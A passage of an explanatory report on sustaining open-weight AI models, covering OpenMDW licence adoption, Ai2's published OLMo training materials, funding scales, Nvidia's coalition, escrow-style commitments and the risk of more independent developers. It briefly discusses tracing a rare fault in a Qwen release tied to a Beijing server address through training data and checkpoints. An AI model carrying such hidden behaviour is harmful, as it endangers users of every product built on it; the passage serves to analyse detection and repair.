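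Sponsors began using the OpenMDW licence without waiting for it to be approved. In *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape*, a census for the licence's own website, cross (2026) counted 48 groups of releases under the licence from 12 publishers at the end of August. Nvidia accounted for 30 of those groups.

A sponsor that adopts a standard licence gives up little except the chance to charge for the model or restrict its use. If Alibaba stopped developing Qwen, a standard licence would not change much, because most Qwen models already have permissive licences. People could keep adapting those models and publish corrected versions. Users of the full-size Qwen 3.8-Max, however, would still need Alibaba's permission for some commercial uses.

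### Enough material to rebuild a model

Ai2 publishes the training data, code, evaluations and intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo models along with the weights. Ai2 says outside researchers have used all of this. For example, scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, Northeastern and the MD Anderson Cancer Center combined Olmo 3 with infini-gram, a search engine for very large text collections, to study how models reason about drug names.

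The same material would have helped with the Qwen upload. If Alibaba had published it for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, researchers could have searched the training data for the Beijing server's address. They could also have tested the checkpoints to see when the behaviour first appeared, though this would have been slow because the behaviour was rare.

Checkpoints also make some repairs cheaper. If researchers trace a fault to a dataset that the sponsor added after 80% of pre-training, they can return to the last checkpoint before that point, remove the dataset and repeat the final fifth. For the 8-billion-parameter model that would cost $1.25 million to train from scratch, this would cost about $250,000 in computing, plus the cost of repeating the post-training. With only the finished weights, they would have to train the fault out of the model, and it might return.

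Most sponsors have good commercial reasons not to publish their recipe and data. Publishing the recipe helps rivals, and publishing the data makes it easier for copyright owners to find their work in it. Companies evidently take the copyright risk seriously, since Dolan writes that OpenMDW's copyright clause came out of feedback from corporate legal teams.

Mozilla's review of open releases found none with a data recipe, but Nvidia says on its open-source website that it releases the weights, data, recipe and evaluations for all seven of its model families. Nvidia also calls a model that nobody can reproduce "just a licensed black box". Anyone who plans to rebuild a company's model should check what the company has actually published.

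This arrangement works only if the sponsor publishes the material before it leaves. Alibaba has not published it for Qwen, so users could not rebuild those models however much money they raised. Users could rebuild OLMo, but Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, by a researcher who worked on the OLMo models, describes them as "far from the frontier in performance", even among models of similar size.

### Who else could pay for the next model

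Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded Ai2, which runs largely on money from his estate. Its main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that the estate set up. Ai2 also receives public money through a $152 million, five-year project to build open models for science, supported by the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia.

The project's funding comes to $30.4 million a year. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the price used for the earlier training estimates, Ai2 could rent about 1,400 advanced chips year-round if it spent nothing on staff. Pre-training GLM-5 on those chips would take nearly five months. The project could therefore afford to train one fairly large model but would have little left for the failed experiments that normally come first.

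Lambert's ATOM Project has called for a much larger effort, an American open-model laboratory with at least 10,000 advanced chips. At the same price, the chips alone would cost $219 million a year, about seven times the annual budget of the Ai2 project. They could finish GLM-5's pre-training in about 20 days. A laboratory of that size could keep pace with a commercial sponsor if it also had the people and the data.

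Other governments and agencies have chosen different approaches. Apertus comes from a Swiss public consortium of two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre. The consortium trained the model on public machines. Much of its cost is therefore computer time, which is hard to compare with a cash budget. In the United States, the Department of Energy and the start-up Arcee AI are building Genesis-Science-1, a model for scientific research with around a trillion parameters. Cross reports that the department plans to release it openly but gives no budget.

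Companies can also pool their resources. Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition includes Mistral, Cursor, Perplexity, LangChain and Black Forest Labs. According to Nvidia, the coalition's first project is a base model that Mistral and Nvidia are developing together, and the other members contribute data, evaluations and expertise. Nvidia trains the model on its own cloud and will base the Nemotron 4 family on it, with the first of those models due in early 2027. The members share knowledge more than money, and if Nvidia stopped supplying the computing, the others would have to find it elsewhere.

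If Alibaba stopped releasing open-weight models today, these projects would reduce the disruption but not replace Qwen at once. Researchers who need a small model could switch to OLMo or Apertus immediately, though with weaker performance. Businesses would probably prefer Google's Gemma or a Nemotron model. A new laboratory on the ATOM Project's scale would come too late for anyone who needed a replacement within a year.

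Many of these alternatives depend on Nvidia, which co-funds Ai2's project, runs the coalition, publishes most of the models under OpenMDW and is buying Hugging Face. Jensen Huang, a prominent advocate of open models, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November. IT168 reports that five days later the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, repeated the company's commitment to open models. Nvidia's interest in selling chips is more reassuring than her statement, because it doesn't depend on who runs the company. But users who left Alibaba for these alternatives could end up relying on another single company.

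### Promises made in advance

Sponsors have a mixed record of keeping promises about the future. Redis abandoned its promise to keep the BSD licence, and Meta published Muse Spark 1.2 later than promised and with strict conditions. In May 2026 Nvidia announced that future releases in four model families would use OpenMDW. Its website lists three of them under that licence and the fourth, Isaac GR00T, under other licences, perhaps because the listed version predates the promise.

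None of these promises covers notice before a withdrawal, fixes for serious faults or the hand-over of safety tools. A useful commitment would have to be specific about each:

- **Notice.** The period should be at least as long as users need to switch. The hospital software firm in the earlier example spent a year having clinicians check its model, so six months' notice would leave it exposed for another six.
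- **Fixes.** The sponsor would name an end date for each model, as software companies often do, and say which faults it will correct before then.
- **Hand-over.** The sponsor would pass its guard models, internal tests and fault records to a named organisation when it stopped maintaining them.

A promise of fixes is worth little if the sponsor goes bankrupt or loses its team. Depositing the tests, training code and data with a foundation at each release would be safer, on the condition that the foundation publishes them if the sponsor leaves. Software customers have long used similar arrangements, known as escrow, to protect themselves against a supplier's failure. The deposit would also give the foundation control over something users need. However, the sponsor would have to trust the foundation with its secrets and might not have the right to share some of the data.

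A sponsor's commitment should cover maintaining existing models rather than releasing new ones. If a sponsor stops releasing models because it found in testing that the next one would help people make weapons, a binding promise to publish that model would be dangerous. The hand-over would also need to exclude tests that contain hazardous information.

With a year's notice from Alibaba, companies could test replacements before their Qwen models became outdated, and research groups could train new sparse autoencoders for another model family. Alibaba would avoid some bad publicity, and outsiders might invest more in Qwen if they could count on the notice. But a government can override any notice period, as happened when Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 three days after its release.

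### Whether more independent developers would be safer

Public funders can withdraw too, and Ai2 lost several leaders in 2026. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, and chief operating officer, Sophie Lebrecht, left, and by May Peter Clark was interim chief executive. The Decoder reports that Microsoft then hired Farhadi and two other researchers, including Hanna Hajishirzi, who led both OLMo and the $152 million project.

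According to GeekWire, Ai2 said that its 2026 programmes were fully funded and that the changes did not affect the five-year project. It has kept publishing since then, and in October it released Olmo-core 3, a new version of its training software, and a small model for writing scientific reports. These releases are encouraging, but they don't show whether Ai2 can train a strong successor to Olmo 3 without the people who left.

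Landay, in the Stanford HAI article, argues that universities are better suited to this work than companies because they can commit to timelines longer than a product cycle. Universities may be more patient, but they still depend on grants, and Microsoft can hire their staff. Ai2 publishes its work as it goes, which is a more dependable advantage because another group could continue the work if the funders left.

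The other objection is that each additional developer could release something dangerous. Suppose each one independently has a 5% chance per year of publishing a model that it should have kept closed. The chance of at least one such release in a year is about 14% with three developers and 40% with ten, and a single release could be enough to cause serious harm. Adding developers therefore increases this risk, even though separate base models make it much less likely that an inherited fault will cause every product to fail together.

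Better testing could offset the added risk of having more developers. If shared test suites and outside reviewers cut each developer's chance of a safety failure to 1%, the chance of at least one failure among ten developers would be about 10%, compared with about 14% among three developers at 5% each. A foundation could run the tests, and a public funder could make them a condition of funding.

The objection also applies much more to some projects than to others. An attacker gains little from a mistake in OLMo if much stronger open models are already available. A laboratory with 10,000 chips might produce the strongest open model, so its decisions about what to publish would need as much outside scrutiny as Alibaba's or Meta's.
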